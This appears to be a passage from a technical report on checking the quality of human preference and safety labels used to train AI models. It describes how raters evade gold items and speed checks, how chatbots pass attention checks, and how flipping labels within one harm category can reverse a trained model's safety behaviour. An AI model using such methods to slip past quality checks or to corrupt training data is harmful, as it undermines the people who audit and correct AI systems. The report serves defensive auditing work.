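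As the last row of the table shows, when the pass mark is close to an honest rater's true accuracy, passing is partly luck. Liu and colleagues argue that a company can't easily avoid this. In their mathematical model, raters earn a bonus for passing and choose how hard to work. If the pass mark is well below the effort the company wants, raters can relax and still pass, so the company has to set it close to that level. With n gold items, the variance of the result then shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n). Going from 10 items to 100 reduces it by a factor of about 4.5, far less than if raters' effort were fixed.

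Raters may also learn to recognize gold items. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) points out that workers can notice and flag the repeats because many people see the same small set. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020) simulated workers who pooled this knowledge. On the larger of two real datasets, the simulated workers could skip about half of their tasks and stay above a 70% pass mark. The simulation assumed that everyone took part, and the researchers expected little benefit if only a tenth did. When they told real workers which items were gold, the workers spent longer on those but didn't neglect the others.

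### Checks that a language model can pass

Language models now pass many attention checks more reliably than people do. Two models passed the check in *Real-World Summarization* that most crowdworkers failed. The AI agent Westwood built for *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025) passed 99.8% of standard attention checks over 6,000 trials. A vendor that relies on such checks could therefore remove a tired worker and keep one who uses a chatbot.

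Westwood's result shows what an agent can do but doesn't measure how many raters use one. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that he overstates the threat, though one of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. Xu and Malkin found no browser agents among their 250 participants in mid-2025. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a newer study, also partly by Prolific employees, that found little sign of chatbots. An outside researcher praised the study but told Retraction Watch that coordinated fraud by people was a broader problem. Vendors probably face less danger from autonomous agents than from ordinary raters who ask a chatbot for each label and so pass the gold items that the chatbot gets right.

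### Majority votes

Suppose three raters are each right 80% of the time and make mistakes independently. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

If three raters choose between two answers and each is independently right 80% of the time, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. If all three copy their answers from the same model, and that model is also right 80% of the time, the vote's accuracy stays at 80% while agreement rises to 100%. Accuracy also stays at 80% if only two of them copy the model, because they always outvote the third rater.

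Errors that raters share for other reasons limit the accuracy of a majority vote in the same way. If every rater gets the same tenth of the items wrong, adding raters cannot raise the majority's accuracy above 90%.

Statistical models of each rater's reliability can also give no weight to "safe" labels from a rater who always chooses "safe". Klie and colleagues found that a third of the projects that could have combined labels reported using a majority vote, and almost none reported using one of these models.

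### Human review

Reviewers can notice problems that automatic checks miss, such as a refusal that lectures the user. But *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* (2016) explains that if one supervisor checks everyone directly, the supervisor's work grows in proportion to the number of raters. It proposes having workers check each other in layers, with the supervisor checking only the top layer.

Vendors can also review a sample of the records. If reviewers read 10% of the records and recognize half of the errors in them, they find only 5% of all errors. They can still identify a bad rater or an unclear instruction this way, but most individual errors remain in the delivered data.

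Written reasons give reviewers more to judge than clicks alone. For *Cultivating Pluralism*, raters justified 28% of their choices after training. The researchers removed people who repeatedly gave poor reasons, copied and pasted them, or seemed to have used AI to write them, but a fluent reason written by a chatbot could still get through.

Reviewers don't always judge independently. One contractor on OpenAI projects told Cox that people post examples in Slack channels and ask whether they are AI-written, and that "usually the answer is yes". People probably post only work that already looks suspicious, but a reviewer who asks the group may adopt its opinion.

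### Activity and speed monitoring

Software can record how long a rater spends on a task, what they type or paste, and when they leave the page. Speed is the most familiar signal. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 64% of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI use mentioned unusually fast work. Very fast work deserves a closer look, whatever the cause.

Xu and Malkin's survey showed that normal speed is much less informative. Mouse clicks didn't help either, averaging 72 for suspected AI users and 69 for the others. Frequent tab switching classified 80% of participants correctly, but its F1 score was only 0.55 because it missed many suspected users and flagged many other people. When Xu and Malkin blocked pasting, 14% of responses arrived with no keystroke data, possibly because those participants had disabled the recording, so vendors should treat missing logs as a warning too.

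Raters can also pass a speed check by waiting. Someone who knows the system flags tasks finished in under a minute can open a task, look at their phone and then click an answer. On a project with a short time limit, the rater with the most unusual times may be the one looking up facts.

### Removal

When a rater fails these checks, the vendor can retrain them, stop sending them work or remove them. *Cultivating Pluralism* mostly gave raters more guidance, but also removed over 350 people who failed several checks.

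Removing a rater doesn't remove the labels they have already submitted. The hate-speech project used about three instructed checks per 100 items in its main phase. If a vendor used yes-or-no gold items at that rate and removed raters after two failures, a random clicker would see four gold items on average, and work through about 130 items in total, before being removed. For *Play Favorites*, other annotators redid the work of anyone the researchers removed, and Klie and colleagues recommend the same. Accuracy on attention checks in the final dataset was over 97%, partly because the researchers had removed the people who failed them.

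Of the researchers who had noticed AI use, 39% had rejected submissions and 39% had blocked workers. Velutharambath and colleagues warn that such penalties are often based on unreliable signals and can make researchers lose valid data.

### Side effects of scoring raters

When a vendor has no gold answer, it can score raters by how often they match the majority, which gives those who need the job a reason to predict what others will say instead of giving their own judgment. Suppose a rater thinks a response is harmful but expects seven out of ten colleagues to call it safe. Answering "safe" would match seven colleagues instead of three. If raters answer this way, agreement rises, but the vendor loses the independent opinions it is paying for. Klie and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being useful once people aim for it, but nobody seems to have measured how often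 this happens in safety rating.

The same score can remove the best rater in a group. Take the vote in which two people copy one chatbot and a third works honestly, with everyone right 80% of the time on yes-or-no items. The honest rater matches the majority when both are right or both are wrong:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

Checks that score workers on how often they match the majority answer can fail when most of the workers on a task copy one another. The copiers' shared answer becomes the majority, so they match it every time. If the one worker who answers independently matches it less than 70% of the time, a vendor with a 70% pass mark would remove the only person doing the work. One person with several accounts can have a similar effect, and *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022) warns that this may lead clients to reject good independent workers.

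Real cases are harder to judge. In the hate-speech project, one applicant passed the attention checks but had an average kappa of only 0.13 with the others on whether comments portrayed immigrants negatively. The researchers removed this applicant, who may have misunderstood the question or had a different idea of what counts as negative. The six who stayed also split four to two on at least one comment.

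Scoring and deadlines can affect reviewers too, though there is little public information about their working conditions. In the power-cut example, a hurried rater missed the charcoal advice 70% of the time. If a reviewer missed it equally often, but independently, both would miss it 49% of the time. If the reviewer has the same deadline and stops reading at the same place, both miss it close to 70% of the time, and the record then has a second person's approval. A vendor that rewards reviewers for speed makes this worse, because approving a record is quicker than explaining what is wrong with it.

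### Which controls catch which failures

In the table, "partly" means the control catches some cases. E marks an entry supported by a study or investigation, and I marks an inference. Most of the evidence comes from surveys and other labeling work, not from safety projects. Removal has no column because it depends on what the other controls find.

| Failure | Identity check | Entry test | Training | Gold items | Majority vote | Human review | Activity and speed |
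| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careless or random clicking | Misses (I) | Catches (E) | Partly (I) | Catches (E) | Partly (I) | Partly (I) | Partly (I) |
| Always answering "safe" | Misses (I) | Partly (I) | Misses (I) | Partly (I) | Partly (I) | Partly (I) | Partly (I) |
| AI-written answers | Misses (E) | Misses (I) | Misses (I) | Partly (E) | Misses (I) | Partly (E) | Partly (E) |
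| Labels chosen by a chatbot | Misses (I) | Misses (I) | Misses (I) | Misses (E) | Misses (I) | Misses (I) | Partly (I) |
| Rented accounts | Partly (E) | Misses (I) | Misses (I) | Misses (I) | Misses (I) | Misses (I) | Partly (I) |
| Rushed reading | Misses (I) | Misses (I) | Misses (I) | Partly (I) | Misses (I) | Partly (I) | Misses (I) |
| A guideline that everyone misreads | Misses (I) | Partly (I) | Partly (I) | Partly (I) | Misses (I) | Misses (I) | Misses (I) |
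| Harm that few raters recognize | Misses (I) | Misses (I) | Partly (I) | Misses (I) | Misses (E) | Misses (I) | Misses (I) |

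## How can a company test delivered data before training on it?

A company can have its own experts relabel a sample of a delivered batch without seeing the vendor's labels, then train small models with and without the batch and compare how they behave. The relabeling gives an error rate, and the comparison shows whether the errors affect the models' behavior. The evidence for these methods comes from statistical theory, simulations and public datasets. Outsiders know much less about the tests that companies run on the data they buy.

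### Deciding what counts as a defect

The buyer has to define a defect before anyone looks at the records, because the same pair can pass under one definition and fail under another. For example, Kumar and colleagues found that only 12% of the pairs they examined combined a safe chosen response with an unsafe rejected one. A buyer who needs that contrast would reject the rest, but a buyer who wants a reward model to learn which of two responses is worse could accept many of them.

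The buyer can count a pair like the cleaning-products one as defective if the policy staff would have chosen the other response. Some defects take less judgment to identify, such as an empty response, the wrong language or a missing rater ID. The buyer should also count separately the pairs on which the policy staff disagree with each other, because these point to a gap in the policy and it would be unfair to count them against the vendor.

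Some errors are more serious than others, so each kind needs its own limit. One chosen response with working instructions for making a poison might justify returning a batch, while a few needless refusals might not.

### How many records to check

Suppose the buyer draws 99 records at random and finds no defects. If 3% of the batch were defective, the chance of this would be

0.97⁹⁹ ≈ 4.9%

so the buyer can rule out an error rate of 3% or more with 95% confidence. Lower rates take more work. Ruling out 1% takes 299 records without a defect, and ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995.

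Returning a batch for a single defect in the sample penalizes good vendors. If 1% of a batch is defective, a random sample of 99 records has only a 37% chance of containing no defects, so the buyer would return nearly two-thirds of such batches.

Acceptance sampling, which the US military first used to check equipment on delivery, limits the risk of accepting a bad batch or rejecting a good one. The buyer chooses an acceptable error rate, an unacceptable one, and the risk of a wrong decision in each case. These determine how many records to check and how many defects to allow. In *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) applied this method to labeled text by simulating inspections of two public datasets whose errors other researchers had already counted. Under their strict plan, a batch with 1% errors passes at least 99%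 of the time, and a batch with 3% errors passes at most 10% of the time.

| Records to check under the strict plan | CoNLL 2003 (names in text), 6.4% errors | IMDB (film reviews), 2.0% errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimate the error rate to within one point | 803 | 992 |
| Check a fixed sample, then decide | 585 | 682 |
| Check one record at a time and stop when the result is clear | 92 | 462 |

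The first row is for a buyer who expects an error rate of about 1%. A buyer who expected 3% would need 1,389 and 1,993 records. Stopping early saves the most work on CoNLL 2003 because its error rate is far above the limit. IMDB's error rate lies between the acceptable and unacceptable rates, so the dataset passed some simulated inspections and failed others. The researchers had not yet tried the method in a live annotation project.

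Few dataset creators check this many records. Klie and colleagues reviewed 591 dataset papers and found that 18% of projects with human annotators reported an error rate. The median error rate was 6%, and the median sample was 200 records. No paper gave a statistical reason for its sample size. If the true error rate in a batch of 1,000 records is 5%, a sample of 200 has a margin of error of 2.75 points, so the estimate could easily be 3% or 7%.

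The calculations also assume that errors in different records are independent. If several records come from the same conversation, the buyer should sample whole conversations.

### Finding errors in a rare category

If self-harm records make up 1% of a batch and are the only ones mislabeled, a random sample of 99 records will include none of them 37% of the time, and the batch will pass. A batch with the same error rate spread across all topics is just as likely to pass, although it is probably much less dangerous to train on.

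Sampling each harm category separately makes errors in rare categories easier to find. With 20 categories, the buyer could check 30 records from each, or 600 in total. A random sample of 600 would contain about six self-harm records. If 10% of the self-harm labels were wrong, the chance of finding at least one error would be 47% with six records and 96% with 30.

With 600 records, almost every good batch will contain a defect, so the buyer needs to allow a few. One possible rule is to investigate any category with at least three defects among its 30 records. This catches a category with 20% errors about 96% of the time. If the true error rate is 1% in every category, the rule triggers an unnecessary investigation in about 6% of batches.

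Languages need the same treatment, but checking 30 records for every combination of 20 categories and 10 languages would take 6,000 records. The buyer can check fewer by sampling each category and each language separately, then looking more closely at combinations that are likely to contain errors, such as self-harm in Hausa. If a language has very few records, like the roughly 170 Indonesian pairs in HelpSteer3-Preference, the buyer can check all of them.

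If the buyer samples small categories more heavily, the overall error rate needs to weight each category by its share of the batch. Suppose self-harm makes up 1% of the records and half of its labels are wrong, while the other 19 categories each have a 2% error rate. A simple average over the 20 categories gives 4.4%, but the true rate is about 2.5%.

### Relabeling blind

The people who check the sample should see the prompt, the responses and the guideline, but not the vendor's label. Otherwise their judgments could shift toward that label, as participants' judgments shifted toward GPT-4's suggestions in the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues.

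*ZooWork-ShopRanker* (2026) gives a simple example of a blind check, though it used pairs of products from an online shop and a language model as the auditor. Claude Opus 5 saw a customer's search and two products in random order, and gave all of its verdicts before seeing any labels. It agreed with 43 of 45 labels (96%), but with so few pairs the 95% confidence interval runs from 85% to 99%. The sample contained 15 pairs from each of three confidence levels, and both disagreements came from the lowest level, so dividing the sample helped to locate the problem.

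Trusted expert auditors also make mistakes, and a buyer can measure how often by mixing in records that the policy staff have already discussed and settled. The buyer can then correct the audit's error rate in the same way as an AI-text detector's flag rate. If the auditors find 80% of errors, wrongly flag 5% of good records and flag 11% of the sample, the true error rate is (0.11 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 8%.

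The corrected error rate depends heavily on how often the auditors wrongly flag good records. If they flag 8% of good records instead of 5%, the corrected rate is about 4%, and if they flag 3%, it is about 10%. To measure a false-flag rate of 5% to within two percentage points, the buyer needs to test the auditors on about 450 good records.

Auditors' mistakes also affect the simple test with 99 records. If they wrongly flag 5% of good records, they will flag at least one in an error-free sample more than 99% of the time, so someone else should review each flag before it counts as an error. If they never flag good records but miss a fifth of the errors, the buyer needs 124 records without a flag, rather than 99, to rule out a 3% error rate.

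### Estimating each rater's accuracy

If several raters labeled the same records and the vendor supplies their IDs, the buyer can estimate each rater's accuracy without relabeling everything. The standard method, Dawid–Skene (1979), starts with a guess at the correct labels, such as the majority vote, and calculates how often each rater labels harmful and safe records correctly. It then uses those rates to update the probability that each record is harmful, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

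Suppose 10% of responses are harmful. A careful rater marks 90% of the harmful ones and 2% of the safe ones as harmful. Two lax raters each mark 30% of the harmful ones and 1% of the safe ones. For a response that the careful rater calls harmful and both lax raters call safe, the two possibilities compare as follows:

harmful: 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.70 ≈ 0.044

safe: 0.90 × 0.02 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.018

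The probability that the response is harmful is 0.044 / (0.044 + 0.018), or about 71%, although a majority vote would call it safe.

*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports simulations in which Dawid–Skene was six to seven percentage points more accurate than majority vote. The advantage fell to about three points when none of the simulated raters was adversarial. The simulated votes were about retail products, and the raters were independent of one another.

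Real raters often aren't independent. If two of three raters copy their answers from the same chatbot, their constant agreement makes them look reliable, and Dawid–Skene may give their labels more weight than the honest rater's. Starting from expert labels instead of the majority vote should reduce this risk. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) did this with 400 human labels when combining the answers of two language models.

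The basic method also treats all harmful records as equally easy to recognize. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an extension, GLAD, which estimates both each record's difficulty and each rater's ability.

Reliability scores are unstable for raters who have labeled few items. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) applied a related method to MultiPref, a public preference dataset. The average reliability score was 0.65, and most raters scored between 0.5 and 0.8. A few scored below 0.4, mainly because they had labeled too few items for a stable estimate. A buyer who asked the vendor to remove everyone below 0.4 would therefore mostly remove raters it had too little data to judge.

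### Searching the rest of the batch

An audit covers a few hundred records, but software can search the rest for labels that look wrong. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes one of the best-known methods. A model learns from part of the batch and predicts the labels of records it hasn't seen. If it gives records labeled harmful an average probability of 0.7 of being harmful, 0.7 becomes the threshold for that label. A record labeled safe that scores 0.8 for "harmful" is then a likely error. If a record passes the thresholds for both labels, the method uses the label with the higher score. Using averages instead of a fixed 50% allows for a model that is more confident about one label than the other.

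The method assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on the correct label, not on the content. This fits careless clicking, but many errors in safety data depend on content, such as slang that raters don't know. If all the raters preferred refusals to questions about household chemicals, the model would learn that preference and the method would not flag those labels.

Many of the labels that confident learning flags are correct. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) applied the method to ten widely used test sets and showed flagged items to five Mechanical Turk workers each. An item counted as an error if fewer than three workers agreed with its label. According to the abstract, this confirmed 51% of the flagged items on average.

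Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, searched safety data with a related method that compares each label with the labels of similar texts. They flagged 15.1% of Anthropic's harmlessness data, 12.4% of its red-teaming data, 7.0% of BeaverTails and 4.5% of PKU-SafeRLHF. Some flags were clearly right, such as the one on a BeaverTails reply that was labeled unsafe even though it told a user that they "cannot legally hack Amazon to get free books". But people did not check all the flags, and the method assumes that similar texts should have the same label. That assumption can fail, because two answers about charcoal grills can differ only in the word "never". Anthropic's raters had also compared responses, so some responses flagged as wrongly labeled "harmless" may have been the less harmful of two.

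An error detector's flags are more useful for finding errors than for counting them. In a case study, Zhu and colleagues found the same number of missed toxic comments with about 90% less human effort. But Klie, Haladjian and colleagues warn that flagged records give a biased estimate of the error rate, so the buyer still needs a random sample to estimate it.

Searching for duplicates can reveal copied refusals, or the same pair with opposite labels. The search should also cover the buyer's tests, since a model trained on a test question may look better than it is. *Natural Language Processing* (2026), a teaching text, recommends dividing data by prompt or conversation so that related pairs can't be split between the training and test sets. Vendors repeat some items on purpose to test their raters, so a duplicate isn't always a defect.

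A buyer can also look for similar pairs that contradict each other. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) gave a language model one pair from HH-RLHF as an example and measured whether this raised or lowered the probability the model gave to the human choice on a similar pair. They flagged the 8,500 most unusual of 160,800 pairs. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged 32% of the flagged pairs to be wrong, compared with 15% of randomly chosen ones. On a similar task given to three models, all three agreed in only 48% of cases.

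*Clean First, Align Later* (2025) describes another approach, which is to train several reward models on a dataset and average their scores. The paper tested removing or reversing the 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of pairs with the smallest gap in average score between the chosen and rejected responses, and reports the best result. A buyer without correct labels wouldn't know which percentage to pick.

To check whether raters judged by appearance, the buyer can train a classifier to predict their choices using only each response's length, headings and opening words. If it correctly predicts 80% of choices on new prompts, when guessing would get 50%, the raters may have preferred long, tidy answers. But length can also indicate quality, so the buyer should test the classifier on the experts' labels for the same pairs. If it predicts only 60% of those, the difference suggests the raters relied too much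 on appearance.

### Training a small model on the batch

An error rate doesn't show what a model will learn from the errors. To find out, the buyer can train some copies of a small model on trusted data alone and others on the same data plus the new batch. The buyer can then compare the two groups on trusted tests to see whether the batch made the model more likely to help with harmful requests or refuse harmless ones.

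Adding a batch changes the amount of data and the mix of topics as well as the labels. To isolate the effect of the labels, a buyer can train two models on the same pairs, one with the vendor's labels and one with the experts'. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) uses this design to compare labels from two automated sources. The comparison has to leave out pairs that one source rated as ties, so the result may not apply to the closest decisions.

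A company needs more than one overall score to judge a batch. Song and colleagues trained a model with DPO on each of several versions of HH-RLHF and measured how often it preferred the right response. The last column covers test pairs whose human labels Gemini had flagged as reversed, scored against the corrected labels.

| Training data | All 8,535 test pairs | 142 reversed test pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
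| Original | 68.45% | 69.01% |
| All flagged pairs deleted, except those with unusual prompts | 68.79% | 72.54% |
| Confirmed errors reversed or deleted | 68.96% | 70.42% |

Cleaning the data raised the overall score by at most half a point, but it raised the score on the reversed pairs by up to 3.5 points. That is only five more pairs out of 142, so the table alone is weak evidence. In a follow-up, the researchers repeated the last part of the training five times on the original data and five times on the repaired data. Every model trained on the repaired data scored higher on the reversed pairs than every model trained on the original data.

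An overall score can also hide harm to one group of users. Suppose a test has 2,000 prompts, 40 of them about self-harm. If training on the new batch raises harmful answers about self-harm from 4 to 24 but prevents 20 harmful answers on other topics, the overall score doesn't change.

The test should contain enough prompts from every category, even those with few examples in the batch. Malware and cyberattacks made up 2.1% of Kumar and colleagues' training prompts but 11.8% of their test prompts. After ordinary DPO training, their models gave harmful responses to 29.7% of test prompts from categories that were rare in training and 16.5% of those from common ones.

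Their results also show why one training run isn't enough. They trained the language model Qwen3-8B three times on the same data, changing only the random starting point and the order of the examples. On one safety test, it gave harmful responses to 46% of prompts on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across the three runs. A buyer who trained one model with a batch of data and one without it could easily mistake a difference of that size for an effect of the batch.

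A test on a very small model may also miss an effect that matters in a larger one. When Kumar and colleagues changed the training method, harmful responses fell by 1.6 points in a model with 1.7 billion parameters and by 29 points in one with 8 billion. They compared methods rather than datasets, and each figure comes from one run, but the results suggest testing more than one model size. They also started from models whose safety training other developers had removed. This is useful for testing data, because it is hard to tell whether a batch improves a model's behavior if the model already refuses nearly every harmful request.

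### Accepting, repairing or returning a batch

The buyer can accept a batch if every category is within its limit and the trained models are no worse on any important test. If the errors are confined to one category, relabeling that category is usually cheaper than returning everything. If an unclear guideline caused the errors, the policy staff need to rewrite it before the data is relabeled, because the vendor's raters would probably make the same mistakes again. The buyer should return a batch that has errors throughout or shows signs that many raters never read the task.

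When returning a batch, the buyer should describe the problem but not reveal which records it audited. Otherwise the vendor could correct only the errors the buyer found. The buyer should then test a fresh sample that still covers each category. If the buyer used only a random sample of 99 each time, the batch with the mislabeled self-harm category would have a 75% chance of passing at least once in three attempts, even if the vendor changed nothing.

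A buyer that repairs the batch itself has to choose between reversing wrong labels and deleting the pairs. To repair their dataset, Song and colleagues reversed the labels on 2,890 pairs and deleted 974. Deleting flagged pairs without review removed 8,344, including 4,969 in which Gemini had found no fault. The two versions produced nearly the same overall accuracy, so the review brought little measurable benefit in that experiment. But it kept thousands of apparently good pairs, which could matter more in a small or expensive dataset.

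### What companies have published

For InstructGPT (2022), a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI screened raters partly by how well their judgments agreed with those of its researchers. Anthropic said that year that it "did not filter workers based on agreement" (quoted in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, 2026), though it banned a few who did very poor work. It chose crowdworkers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, and let them decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. It hoped that more varied data would be worth about as much as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

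Raters were free to define "harmless" themselves, which may be one reason Zhu and colleagues flagged so many of Anthropic's labels. It also makes the flags harder to interpret, because a rater could disagree with the others without making a mistake.

Meta's 2023 paper on Llama 2 reports that data from different vendors led to markedly different models. This supports training on each vendor's data separately, since merging the deliveries would have hidden the difference.

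Nvidia filtered HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 partly by how much raters disagreed. Such filtering can't remove errors that all the raters make. Song and colleagues searched the 8,433 HelpSteer2 responses with the top helpfulness score and found 70 suspicious ones that closely resembled a low-scoring response. A check with Gemini confirmed a contradiction in 18 of these cases, compared with 4 of 70 in a random control group. The errors included invented citations and wrong dates, which are easy to miss in a fluent answer.

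*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes filtering on a much larger scale. Its developers trained a reward model on pairs that people had verified. They then kept unverified pairs only if the label agreed with that model and with either another reward model or language-model judges. About 5 million pairs passed. These pairs came from existing sources rather than a vendor, but a buyer could use the same method.

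The largest buyers disclose much less. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI got any credit in the 2025 transparency index for disclosing its instructions to raters, so outsiders can't tell what either company would count as a defect or how many defects it accepts. In 2026, Anthropic reported searching contractor exchanges for dangerous biological content, not wrong labels.

### Deleting minority judgments

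Most of these filters remove labels that conflict with other raters' labels or a model's output, including some from the only raters who recognized a harm. If only raters from the targeted group recognize a coded insult, for example, Dawid–Skene may estimate that they label too many responses harmful. A search for contradictions may flag their labels because similar responses are labeled "safe", and a reward model that can't detect the insult will contradict them too.

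The effect of filtering could be large enough to change a policy. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing highly inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts, although their detailed results support a smaller effect. Filtering with a model has another drawback, because a company pays people partly to find out where its models are wrong.

To protect unusual data, Song and colleagues never deleted a pair if its prompt was among the 1.5% least similar to the others. This kept only 39 pairs that Gemini had judged to be wrong, so it had little downside. But it doesn't protect unusual opinions about common prompts, and the coded insult could appear in an ordinary conversation.

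Keeping every label isn't a good answer either, since some disagreement comes from raters who clicked at random. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest treating disagreement according to its cause. A company would exclude or down-weight answers with no real opinion behind them, rewrite questions that raters misunderstood, and keep stable differences of opinion. To find a consistent misunderstanding, such as always taking "helpful" to mean "informative", the company has to ask raters how they understood the question.

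Before deleting anything, a company can compare how much the filter would remove from each language and group of raters. If it would remove 5% of labels overall but 30% of those from Swahili speakers, the raters may be careless, or they may be applying knowledge that the filter doesn't account for. Policy staff and independent Swahili speakers should read a sample of those records before the company decides whether to remove them. The company should also keep the original labels so that it can restore them if the filter turns out to be wrong.

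## How do labelling errors change a trained model's behavior?

Random labelling errors weaken what a model learns from preference data but rarely reverse it. But errors concentrated in one kind of content can reverse the model's behavior on that content, even if they make up a small share of all labels. The evidence comes from mathematics and controlled experiments, mostly on small open models, in which researchers deliberately flipped labels. All the experiments used public or synthetic data, so they show what wrong labels can do but not how much harm vendors' errors have done.

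### How training uses a preference pair

A reward model gives a response y to a prompt x a score, written r(x, y). Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one response:

P(chosen response preferred) = σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

Here y_c is the chosen response and y_r is the rejected one. The function σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce this loss, where log is the natural logarithm:

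loss = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

If the chosen response scores 2 points higher, the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13.

DPO uses the same loss without a separate reward model. In place of each score, it uses the change in how likely the language model is to write the response:

loss = −log σ(β log[π(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x)] − β log[π(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x)])

π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training writes y in reply to x, and π_ref(y | x) is the same probability for the frozen copy. The number β controls how far the model moves from that copy. Suppose training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one. With β = 0.1, the gap is 0.1 × log 4 ≈ 0.14, which corresponds to a preference of only 53%, so training keeps pushing. A larger β would produce the same gap from a smaller change.

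In both methods, a pair pushes on the model with strength 1 − σ(gap). If the model agrees with the label by a gap of 3, the push is about 0.05. If it disagrees by the same amount, the push is 0.95, twenty times as strong. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, point out that mislabeled pairs are often ones where the model disagrees with the label. A model that has already learned the right preference therefore gets some of its strongest pushes from wrong labels.

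### Random errors weaken a preference

Suppose careful raters prefer response A to response B with probability p, and random mistakes then reverse a share e of the labels. The share of labels that favor A is

q = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p)

The first term is the share of labels that were for A and stayed that way, and the second is the share that were for B but were changed to A by mistake. With p = 0.9 and e = 0.2, q is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74.

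With enough data, the loss is lowest when the model's predicted preference equals q, so the score gap is log(q / (1 − q)). The mistakes reduce the gap from log(0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 2.20 to log(0.74 / 0.26) ≈ 1.05. The model still scores A higher, but by less than half as much.

The formula is equivalent to q − 0.5 = (1 − 2e)(p − 0.5). Random errors pull the preference toward 50%, but they can't reverse it unless more than half the labels are wrong. Wang, Liu and colleagues tested the formula on a single comparison with a clear right answer, which they labeled thousands of times. The learned preference settled near 80% with 20% of the labels flipped and near 60% with 40% flipped, as the formula predicts.

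Real training sets usually have only one or a few labels per pair. If 40% of labels were flipped, the gap in the example would be 0.32. That still favors the right response, but chance patterns in the data can easily obscure such a weak signal. A large model can also memorize individual wrong labels.

### Errors in one category can reverse it

Suppose that 500 of 10,000 pairs concern self-harm, and that raters misread a guideline and flip 80% of the labels in that category. Only 400 labels, or 4% of the total, are flipped. If 90% of the self-harm labels would otherwise have favored the better response, the share that does so falls to 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26.

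| Errors | Wrong labels overall | Learned preference for the better response | Score gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| Random, across all pairs | 4% | 0.87 | 1.88 |
| Random, across all pairs | 20% | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| 80% of the self-harm pairs | 4% | 0.26 on self-harm, 0.90 elsewhere | −1.05 on self-harm, 2.20 elsewhere |

The second and fourth rows have the same number of wrong labels. The random errors have little effect, while the concentrated ones teach the model to prefer the worse response when the user is at risk. Even a 20% rate of random errors does less damage on that subject.

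The calculation assumes that the model learns about self-harm separately from everything else. In practice, the other 9,500 pairs may move the model back toward the right preference, or the model may apply the reversed preference to similar requests.

Raters can also share an error because they work under the same conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that long exposure to stressful or distressing work might shift raters' preferences in the same direction. Suppose raters choose the better response 90% of the time when rested and 40% of the time when distressed. If distressed raters supplied 90% of the labels in a category, the learned preference for the better response would be 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.45, which slightly favors the worse response.

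The paper presents this as a hypothesis and reports no experiment testing it. It also acknowledges that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and little comes from preference ranking. The same arithmetic applies to errors that raters share for other reasons, such as a short deadline.

### Experiments with flipped labels

*CompassDPO* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) randomly flipped the preference labels on up to 30% of the roughly 27,000 training pairs in a version of PKU-SafeRLHF. It trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, on the resulting data and tested it on unflipped data. The table gives the share of the model's responses that an automated safety judge called harmful. The methods other than DPO change its loss to make it less sensitive to wrong labels. The win rate is the share of comparisons that another language model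 decided in the trained model's favor.

| Method | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | Win rate, 0% → 30% flips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 57.1% | 60.8% | 66.3% | 69.1% | 44.2% → 41.8% |
| cDPO | 60.3% | 66.2% | 67.0% | 71.3% | 45.3% → 42.7% |
| rDPO | 57.8% | 59.0% | 60.9% | 65.7% | 46.5% → 43.0% |
| Dr.DPO | 17.0% | 19.9% | 24.6% | 32.0% | 57.4% → 52.9% |
| CompassDPO | 13.0% | 17.0% | 18.9% | 22.1% | 59.9% → 55.1% |

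Before this training, the judge classified 73.3% of the model's responses as harmful. Ordinary DPO lowered that to 57.1%, but flipping 30% of the labels undid about three-quarters of the improvement. The choice of method mattered more than the flips, since Dr.DPO with 30% of labels flipped still produced far fewer harmful responses than ordinary DPO with no flipped labels.

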